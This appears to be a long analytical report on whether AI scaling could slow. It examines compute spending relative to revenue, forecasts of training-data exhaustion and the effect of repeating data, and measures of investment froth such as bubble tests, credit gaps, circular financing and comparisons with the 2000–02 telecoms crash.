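Anthropic's commitments are larger relative to its income. The company has signed for about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. That averages $105 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion now. To keep its compute bill at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue averaging $182 billion a year over the period, 2.7 times its current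 revenue. Much of its revenue is not under long-term contract.

A high ratio of planned spending to revenue doesn't always lead to trouble. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Demand then surged, and by the end of July 2026 its annualized revenue was a reported $65 billion. But this is one successful case, and a developer whose sales never grew could have started with the same ratio.

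Some commitments are less binding than they look. Either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*.

Published plans are another possible leading indicator, though companies revise them every quarter. The four companies' guidance for 2026 capex was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The Next Web (2026) reports that outside analysts' consensus rose more, from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

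October's small cut was an ambiguous signal. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, and its quarterly capex came in about $5 billion below plan, because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Its cloud platform, Azure, grew 48% over the year, faster than in the previous quarter. An observer who saw only the capex figure might have reported weakening demand.

A sudden fall in revenue, the denominator, can also make intensity misleading. Intensity would rise even if spending had not, and would keep rising until the company managed to cut its spending. Because intensity could peak after the boom had ended, it is best read as a coincident or lagging indicator.

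### Level or growth?

The case for watching growth in intensity starts from a simple identity. The computing power that companies buy equals intensity, times income, times performance per dollar. Its yearly growth factor is therefore the product of the other three:

$$g_{\text{compute}}=g_{\text{intensity}}\times g_{\text{income}}\times g_{\text{performance}}$$

On Epoch AI's trends, capex grows 1.7-fold a year and operating cash flow 1.23-fold, so the ratio of capex to cash flow grows about 1.38-fold. If that ratio stayed at its present record, capex would grow only as fast as cash flow, and the computing power bought would grow 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold. Scaling would slow markedly even with intensity at a record high, so growth in intensity is a better guide to the pace of scaling than the level of intensity.

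The opposing argument is that the level of spending intensity determines how long growth can continue. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites estimates by the investment bank Jefferies that capex took 41% of the cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2023 and would take 92% in 2026. At 41%, the companies could double their capex using only operating cash flow, but above 100%, any further increase depends on lenders and shareholders, who could refuse to fund it.

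The level of spending also shows how much would be at stake if it fell. S&P Global reports that the five companies accounted for 13% of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028.

S&P Global describes four phases of an investment cycle: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. In its account, the cycle turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Neither the level nor the growth of spending intensity measures that return. Capex would rise relative to cash flow in both a healthy build phase and an overshoot.

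The level is most useful at 100% of operating cash flow, because crossing that threshold changes who has to agree to the next increase. Passing other thresholds mostly just sets a record. Companies raised their plans after the capex estimate for 2026, then $667 billion, passed the dot-com share.

### What would count as a slowdown

One workable rule would track year-over-year growth in the five cloud companies' combined quarterly capex. A slowdown would be two successive quarters of growth below 35%, half the trend rate, with growth down at three or more of the companies. The last condition corresponds to the NBER's requirement that a decline be widespread, and it would prevent one company's troubles from triggering the rule.

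This rule would be slow to detect a halt in growth. If capex had been growing 70% a year and then stopped growing, year-over-year growth would still be 49% in the first flat quarter, 30% in the second and 14% in the third. The rule would be met in the third quarter, but the accounts would appear about a month after that quarter ended, ten months after growth stopped. Accepting a single low reading would save three months but make false alarms more likely.

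Rental prices can help show why spending has slowed. If capex growth falls while the price of renting a chip rises, supply is probably the problem, as it was at Microsoft. If both fall, customers or investors are more likely to be pulling back. Chip sales can help show whether the slowdown extends beyond the five companies. With capex growing 35% and performance per dollar growing 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold, the computing power of chips sold should grow about 1.8-fold to 2-fold a year. If it still grew 2.5-fold, other buyers would probably account for the difference.

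Combined growth at the four companies that reported third-quarter results in October was 84%, far from this threshold, and only Microsoft's growth was below 35%. Vanguard reports consensus forecasts that spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, or roughly 42%, and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If so, the rule would give its signal in 2028. Analysts' recent record is a reason to doubt these forecasts. Goswami cites Goldman Sachs's finding that analysts expected capex to grow about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, but it grew more than 50% each year.

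## Data exhaustion

Data exhaustion is the point at which training needs more useful data than exists or can be made at acceptable cost. A developer that can pay for more compute also needs more data to use it well. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, five times the training compute requires about 2.2 times as many tokens, but the stock of text on the web grows by only a few percent a year.

### What could run out

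The most familiar stock is public human text, meaning everything people have written that a web crawler can reach. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to Epoch AI. Developers keep only part of this, discarding spam, duplicates and pages that software generated from templates. The part they can lawfully use is smaller still, and its size depends on the country, on contracts and on unresolved copyright cases. Epoch AI's estimates adjust for quality but not for copyright.

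The supply of newly made data is limited only by the cost of making it. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues calculate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, though it is less clear how useful those words are for training.

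### How the forecast date moved

Villalobos and colleagues, who worked with Epoch AI, estimate the stock of useful text, project the size of the largest training dataset, and find the year in which the two meet. One projection extends the past growth of datasets. The other starts from forecasts of training compute, *C*, and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the dataset *D* is then

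$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Useful stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons for the change. The first version defined high-quality data as a roughly even mix of selected web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers found that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others found that models can learn from the same text several times, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

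A stock thirty times as large moved the date by only four years, which is about what the formula for the time to a ceiling implies. At Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.7-fold growth a year, datasets take 3.4 years to grow thirtyfold. The growth of the web hardly affects the date. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3% a year, while Epoch AI's director gave 7% in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, and the difference shifts the date by less than two months.

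The date also depends on how developers use their compute. Many train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. If developers used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the crossing would come in 2027. If they used a hundred times the recommended number, it would have come in 2025.

A crossing date is not a forecast that progress will stop. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues called their assumptions unrealistic because those assumptions did not allow for major gains in data efficiency. Epoch AI staff polled at the time gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

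### The forecast in 2026

The 2022 forecast of demand was accurate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, exceeding the estimated stock of high-quality text in about the year predicted. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Some of the data behind such models is not human text, but they exceeded the estimate mainly because it was too low.

It is too early to score the 2024 version of the forecast. Among developers that publish a figure, datasets have stopped growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for its larger model, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) reports 23.5 trillion. If the largest dataset had grown 2.7-fold a year since Llama 3, it would have reached about 130 trillion tokens by June 2026. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that is more than four times any other entry and looks like an inference from the model's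 training compute.

The leading American developers don't publish their token counts, so estimates vary widely. If the outside estimate of 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos is right, the model would have trained on 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a fifth of the stock. DeepSeek used about 670 tokens for each parameter that is active at a time. At that ratio, Mythos would have trained on about 335 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock. The 20-token rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it may not suit newer designs.

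OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human data for training and Ilya Sutskever's claim that the world had reached "peak data". They could be right if they meant that leading developers had already used most of the good public text, but outsiders can't check this.

### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what a repeated token is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They fitted the value of repetition to

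$$D'=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D*′ is the amount of fresh data that would do as much good. They estimated *R*\* at about 15.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

This formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it can't represent extra passes making a model worse. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which this happened. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) adds a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the predicted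 optimum was seven passes under the older formula and three passes with a larger model under the new one. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had 8% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. That result is more worrying for developers, who would face the same limit if they ran out of new text but kept building larger models. The largest models tested are hundreds of times smaller than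 frontier models, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repeating data, but not for better training methods, which could reduce the amount of data needed. Kim and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this would match the standard method with 5.2 times less data. They tested it mainly on 200 million tokens, about a millionth of Epoch AI's estimate.

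### Other kinds of data

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, works best where software can check the results. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. The evidence is mixed for ordinary prose. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can produce more uniform and less realistic text, though mixing in human text reduces the damage. To limit this damage, DeepSeek filters batches of machine-generated pages out of its web data. The web can therefore keep growing without adding much text that is useful for training.

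Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs very little human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens during training. Epoch AI also attributes a tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning methods. By the square-root rule relating text to compute, that saving would reduce the text needed to about a third.

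Images and video might increase the public stock of training data tenfold or more. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that this wasn't enough to prevent a bottleneck, while Epoch AI later wrote that it could keep datasets growing until 2030. These conclusions are compatible, because growing datasets would use up a tenfold increase in little more than two years. Both depend on a convention for converting images into tokens, and it is unclear how much training on images improves a model's grasp of language.

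Private messages and closed platforms hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, which would triple the largest estimate of raw web text. Villalobos and colleagues expect most of it to remain unavailable, because using it would violate people's privacy and because competing companies each hold a part.

The table converts these gains into time, assuming that demand for data grows 2.7-fold a year.

| Source of the gain | Size of the gain | Delay in the crossing |
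|---|---|---|
| New regularisation method, from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* | 1.3-fold | 3 months |
| Adding computer code to text (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 2-fold | 8 months |
| Private text | 3-fold | 13 months |
| Reasoning methods | about 3-fold | 14 months |
| Strong weight decay and averaged models (Kim and colleagues) | 5.2-fold | 20 months |
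| Images and video | 10-fold | 28 months |

The gains are not independent, because two of the methods address the same problem and developers already train on a great deal of code, so the delays cannot simply be added up to a total of about seven years. Synthetic data is the only source that could remove the limit altogether, but it is not in the table because there is no general measure of how much human text it can replace.

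### Hubbert and the oil reserves

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, forecast oil production from an estimate of the total that would ever be extracted. Output of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of output over time is the total extracted. Hubbert drew a bell-shaped curve that matched past output and whose area equaled the estimated total. (He later fitted logistic curves, which have the problems described earlier.) For the United States, a total of 150 billion barrels put the peak at about 1965, and 200 billion put it at about 1970.

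American oil output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. Output passed the old record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day by 2024. Hubbert's forecast for the world failed sooner. He expected a peak of 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but actual output that year was about twice as high and still rising.

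The accurate date came from the higher of his two estimates of total oil, which was a third larger than the lower one but moved the date by only five years. Like Epoch AI's crossing date, his date depended little on the size of the stock as long as extraction techniques stayed the same. Those techniques took 38 years to change enough to reverse the decline. A data limit that lasted a quarter as long would still matter a great deal to anyone building data centres today.

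Dividing oil reserves by annual use is a worse way to predict when oil will run out. In 1980 the world's proved reserves were about 680 billion barrels, or roughly 30 years of supply. Over the next 40 years the world used more than a trillion barrels and ended with reserves of about 1.7 trillion, or some 50 years of supply. Proved reserves are only the oil that companies have found and can extract profitably at current prices with current techniques. When prices rise or techniques improve, more of the oil in the ground counts as reserves. Some of the increase is doubtful, because several governments raised their figures in the 1980s without reporting large discoveries, but some of it must have been real, because the world has since used more oil than the 1980 reserves contained.

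Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of useful text, like an estimate of oil reserves, can grow as technology improves. Better filtering increased it fivefold without any new text, much as fracturing turned shale into a source of oil. Higher prices might also increase it, since developers currently spend far less on data than on compute and could spend more.

Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text* reports that Tamay Besiroglu, one of Villalobos's co-authors, compared the demand for text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource. The comparison fails in one respect, because training on a text doesn't use it up. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is about eight times the size of a 36-trillion-token dataset, but that doesn't mean it will last for eight years or eight training runs. A developer that has used every page can use them all again for its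 next model, but it can't make the dataset much larger.

### What could be read now

Four figures would show how close developers are to the limit.

| Indicator | Who holds it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in the largest run, relative to the useful stock | Developers know the tokens; Epoch AI estimates the stock | Often for downloadable models, seldom for the leading American ones |
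| Average passes per token | Developers | Rarely, and sometimes for only one stage of training |
| Price of licensed text | Publishers, platforms and developers | Partly, through company accounts and court records |
| Share of training compute spent on data other than human text | Developers | Almost never |

Measuring the share of available text used in training requires a common unit, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion under other developers' methods. Estimating the stock of available text is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's central estimate rose thirtyfold in two years, and such a revision could make the share fall sharply even while developers were using more text than ever.

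Counting passes per token avoids that problem because it shows what a developer did with its text. DeepSeek's corpus contains more than 32 trillion tokens and its larger model trained on 33 trillion, so the average was about one pass. LLaDA's developers made two passes over a specially selected trillion tokens. Neither figure suggests a severe shortage, although the average can be low even when the best material is repeated many times. An average above four in several frontier models would be much stronger evidence of a shortage, since fresh text would then be clearly more valuable than another pass.

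The price of data licences can reveal scarcity even when developers keep their datasets secret. Reddit, for example, told investors in 2024 that it had signed licences worth $203 million over two to three years. But prices can also rise because a court strengthens copyright protection, and few contracts state a price per word.

The share of compute spent outside human text is the hardest measure to interpret, because it would rise if developers ran short of text but also if reinforcement learning gave better returns, as it did for GPT-5. Passes per token could help distinguish these two causes, since a developer that prefers reinforcement learning has no need to repeat its text more often.

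Data exhaustion involves both measuring the present and forecasting. A developer could already publish how much text it has used and how often it has repeated that text. The date of exhaustion is a forecast, and the size of the stock of useful text is partly one too, because what counts as useful depends on filters and training methods that researchers have yet to invent. Public monitoring doesn't cover the present state or the forecasts very well. None of the six headline figures on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026 measures data.

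## Investment froth

Developers can buy more data and computing power only while somebody is willing to pay. Customers have covered part of the cost of AI, and investors and lenders much of the rest. Investment is frothy when prices and lending terms are based more on optimism, or on the hope of reselling at a higher price, than on likely earnings. A reliable measure of froth would show how vulnerable scaling is to investors and lenders becoming less optimistic.

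### Two meanings of "bubble"

In one sense, a bubble is a price above what an asset is worth. A share is worth the cash it will pay its owners, discounted for delay and risk. If the payout next year is *D*, payouts grow at a rate *g* forever, and investors require a return of *r*, the value is

$$P=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

With a payout of $1, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $25. At 6% growth it is worth $50. Nobody can predict growth over the coming decades to within two percentage points, so a price that a sceptic thinks is double what it should be may reflect only a modest disagreement about future growth.

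Uncertainty about growth can also raise a share's value. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth either $16.67 or $50, an average of about $33, although expected growth is still 4%. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2006) uses this effect to argue that technology share prices may have been reasonable at the time, even though they later collapsed.

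In the other sense, a bubble is a rise in price that makes a crash likely. Researchers can test this definition without estimating true value. Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for work on asset prices, insists on this definition. He argues that calling something a bubble is meaningless unless one can predict the fall, and that nobody has shown reliably that such falls are predictable. After a crash, people remember whoever warned of it and forget the warnings that came years too early or proved wrong.

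Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) partly agrees, noting that experts rarely forecast bubbles before they burst. A Chinese review of 914 AI companies, 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the decade before. If AI shares crash, some of those warnings will seem prescient whether or not they were based on good evidence.

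### Do run-ups predict crashes?

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested Fama's claim in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups. Of these, 21 were followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

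| Two-year return above the market | Share of run-ups followed by a crash |
|---|---|
| At least 50 points | 20% |
| At least 100 points | 53% |
| At least 150 points | 80% |

Fama was right that average returns after a run-up were not unusually low, because industries that didn't crash often kept rising. Even in the run-ups that ended in a crash, prices typically rose about another 30% over roughly half a year before they peaked. An investor who sold every industry as soon as it met the definition of a run-up would have gained little.

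A sharp run-up in prices made a crash much more likely. That risk matters more to a company planning a data centre than to a trader, because the company needs funding to stay available throughout construction and gains nothing if prices keep rising.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that the run-ups that crashed tended to have more volatile prices, faster price acceleration, more sales of new shares and larger gains among young companies. These findings are less certain because they compared many features across only 40 cases. Even the crash rate of 53% has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 68%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several industries often boomed together.

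The evidence on share sales is mixed. *Updating our AI bubble call* finds no obvious long-term correlation between the number of companies going public and market crashes. This is compatible with the finding of Greenwood and colleagues, who looked only at industries that had already boomed and also counted new shares from listed companies.

### A test for explosive prices

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, look for a particular pattern in prices. Someone who knowingly overpays for a share must expect the overpriced part to keep growing, since otherwise there would be no profit in holding it. During a bubble, then, the ratio of price to dividends should grow faster as it gets higher. In simplified form, they fit

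$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\alpha+\beta y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where *y* is the price-dividend ratio and *ε* is a random shock. If *β* is zero, the ratio wanders at random. If *β* is negative, the ratio tends to return to its average, and if *β* is positive, it grows explosively.

A bubble could have begun at any time, so the test estimates *β* over every sufficiently long period that ends in the current month. It takes the strongest evidence of explosive growth and compares it with what a random walk would produce by chance. It repeats this every month using only data up to that month, so anyone could run it in real time.

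The test identified the booms before the crashes of 1929 and 1987 in monthly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2010. It also signalled continuously from November 1995 to August 2001, a period that includes the dot-com boom. The S&P 500 was at about 600 in November 1995, peaked above 1,500 in March 2000, and was still at 777 at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002. The test correctly detected unusual price behaviour, but it did not usefully indicate when prices would fall or how far.

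The test also gave a signal during the collapse of 2008–09, because a ratio can fall explosively as well as rise. Explosive growth in a ratio may reflect rapidly improving prospects, so interpreting the test still requires an estimate of value. The test can provide little information about Anthropic, whose shares have traded only since 19 November 2026.

### Credit gaps

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have studied borrowing instead of prices. Their main indicator, the credit gap, is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-term trend. Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability*, tested it on 34 countries and 38 banking crises since 1960. A gap of at least four percentage points preceded 79% of the crises and gave false alarms about 18% of the time. Because banking crises are rare, most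 signals would still have been false alarms.

The credit-to-GDP gap is also hard to measure in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the American gap were often as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. BIS researchers reply that the gap still gave useful warnings when they estimated the trend at each date without later data. Bank regulators now use the gap as a guide to when banks should hold extra capital, a precaution that makes sense even if many warnings are false.

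The credit gap was designed to predict banking crises, and the dot-com crash didn't cause one in the United States. For AI, it is more useful for judging how far the damage from a crash would spread than for predicting one. The bonds that the large cloud companies are selling this year equal about 1% of American GDP. Even if all of that were additional American debt, borrowing at this rate would take four years to raise the credit gap by four points.

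### Azhar's five gauges

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar uses a dashboard of several measures, each rated green, amber or red, to distinguish a boom from a bubble. He defines a bubble as a period when prices and investment rise rapidly and valuations move far from realistic earnings power. *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) gives the ratings for November 2025.

| Gauge | What it measures | Reading in November 2025 |
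|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI investment relative to GDP | Green |
| Industry strain | AI investment relative to AI revenue | Red |
| Revenue momentum | Growth of AI revenue | Green |
| Valuation heat | Share prices relative to earnings | Worsening, not red |
| Funding quality | How secure the financing is | Worsening, not red |

Under Azhar's rule, AI is still in a boom if no more than one gauge is red, two red gauges call for caution, and three or more mean a bubble and imminent trouble. One gauge had turned red by November 2025, partly because Azhar had stopped including forecast revenue in the calculation.

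In early 2026, Azhar's *Markets & Investment* reported two amber gauges and none red. Investment had fallen from 6.1 times AI revenue to 4.7 times in five months, and Azhar expected it to drop below three by the second quarter. He wrote this before much of this year's borrowing and before share prices fell in the autumn. Some of the underlying figures have since improved and others have worsened. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had more than tripled by August, but the cloud companies' bond sales more than doubled over the year.

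Azhar chose the thresholds by studying two centuries of technology booms. He says at least three gauges were red before each crash he studied, including those after the railway boom of 1872 and the telecoms boom of 2000. But a rule is easy to fit to past crashes when its designer already knows the outcomes. He doesn't say how many booms had three red gauges and no crash afterward. It should be possible to check, because *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations, of which 37 led to bubbles and 14 did not.

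The threshold for Azhar's industry-strain gauge is also puzzling. Telecoms investment peaked at just over four times revenue, yet the gauge was not red for AI at 4.7 times. Either the threshold for red is above the telecoms peak, or the colour also depends on whether the ratio is rising or falling. Azhar finds the falling ratio reassuring, but if it affected the colour, readers need to know how much.

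The choice of which revenue to count matters even more. Azhar counted $13.8 billion of AI revenue for December 2025, or about $166 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the time, so most of his total came from other companies. If that total includes cloud companies' income from renting chips to AI developers, the same money could be counted twice, once when a customer pays the developer and again when the developer pays for computing.

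Other dashboards can give quite different impressions. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System* tracks 13 signals and reported that seven were flashing in October 2026. Without a record of how each set of signals performed in real time, readers have little basis for preferring one to the other.

### Debt and share prices in late 2026

In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the large cloud companies would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It also equals about two-fifths of the capital spending that analysts expect from the five largest cloud companies in 2026.

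The Bank of England also estimated these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup lending facilities as well as borrowed money. The total is about five times the companies' annual operating cash flow of roughly $800 billion. Many of the commitments pay for equipment the companies would have bought anyway, but they are harder to cut than spending that is only planned.

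The IMF gave a similar warning in October. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes how disappointing profits could cause AI-related shares to fall. Losses would be larger because cloud companies are borrowing more and investors have borrowed to buy the shares. Governments, already deep in debt, would have less room to support the economy than in past crises.

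S&P Global found in September that AI investment had not yet developed the fragile financing of the dot-com era. In 2021, companies in the S&P 500 held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capital spending, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. Shares in the large cloud companies also looked less expensive relative to past valuations than the rest of the index did.

The disagreement is partly about timing. S&P Global compares the present with 2000, while the Bank of England is worried about the direction of change. Both see the shift from cash to debt as a risk, and S&P Global notes that the cash cushion has been shrinking since 2021. S&P Global's comparison of valuations is less reassuring than it appears, because a rise in the value of a company's stake in an AI developer can increase its reported earnings, which makes its shares look cheaper relative to earnings. In the first quarter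 of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their operations, much of it paper gains on investments. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

Nvidia's share price then fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq index fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia's fall exceeded the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash, but their definition applies to a whole industry, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by less than half that threshold.

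Nvidia's fall reflected more than investors' views of AI. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) points to a board investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had reached China, and high inflation. Huang's return brought a brief recovery, but Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) reports that it didn't settle investors' wider concerns about the industry. Nvidia fell another 7% on 25 November, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026).

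Funding continued during the fall. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, near the low point. That would cover about two years of computing at its current rate of spending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that the disruption had hardly spread to other markets, although it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

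Weaker borrowers have had more trouble. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, pays about 7% interest on almost all its existing debt. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of CoreWeave's new bonds want 15% to 16%. The comparison exaggerates the rise in its borrowing rate because contracts with highly rated customers back the older debt but not the new bonds. Still, a company that must pay $155 million a year in interest on each new $1 billion, instead of $70 million, will find far fewer data centres worth building. Interest rates on new debt are probably a better indicator of whether scaling can continue than Nvidia's share price.

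### Circular financing and special-purpose vehicles

In circular financing, a supplier gives its customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. For example, Landymore (2026) reports in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* that Nvidia will put $30 billion into OpenAI and another $105 billion into one of its data centres. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips, so much of this money will return to Nvidia as sales. Those sales can raise Nvidia's share price, which makes further investments easier, even before OpenAI's customers have paid for the computing.

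Deals in which a supplier finances its customers can be sound. Car manufacturers have long lent money to car buyers, and OpenAI has real and fast-growing revenue. But if a customer fails, the supplier can lose both the money it provided and future orders. This happened to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that in 2000 had committed up to $8.1 billion to financing its customers, when Winstar and others went bankrupt.

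Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 circular AI deals since 2023 that exchange about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. That is 68 cents of financing for every dollar of committed revenue. The ECB says circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge, which is a problem for any measure that divides investment by revenue.

A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Meta used this structure for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint company to own the site, with Meta holding 20%. A vehicle on Blue Owl's side sold about $27 billion of bonds. Meta will rent the finished data centre, and the rent will repay the bondholders.

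The bonds don't count as Meta's debt. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but it has promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value if it leaves within a certain period. Meta is most likely to leave if AI demand disappoints, which is also when the data centre would be worth least. The debt figure in Meta's accounts leaves out this risk.

### The telecoms crash of 2000–02

The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. In July 2002 Michael Powell, America's chief telecoms regulator, told Congress that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value. WorldCom, one of the largest operators, went bankrupt that month. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003.

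Internet traffic kept growing after the crash at close to its earlier pace. In *Internet Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko (2003) estimated that American backbone networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 at the end of 2002, a fourfold increase.

The companies building the networks had expected traffic to grow much faster than it did. WorldCom had helped spread the claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would mean nearly 160-fold growth in two years. Demand was growing fast, but companies had borrowed to serve more demand than there was. An investor in telecoms shares could therefore have correctly forecast that internet use would keep doubling each year and still have lost money.

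Computing also continued to improve. World chip sales fell 32% in 2001, but the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers rose from 88 trillion operations a second in November 2000 to 293 trillion in November 2002. Higher earnings didn't guarantee a good investment, however. Cisco, which makes network equipment, earned almost four times as much in 2025 as in 2000, but its shares didn't regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

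Internet traffic could keep growing after telecoms investment collapsed because companies had already laid far more fibre than they were using, but AI has no comparable reserve of unused capacity. Azhar notes that six-year-old chips remain in service because customers still want them. Existing chips could keep serving users after a crash, but larger training runs would need a growing share of them.

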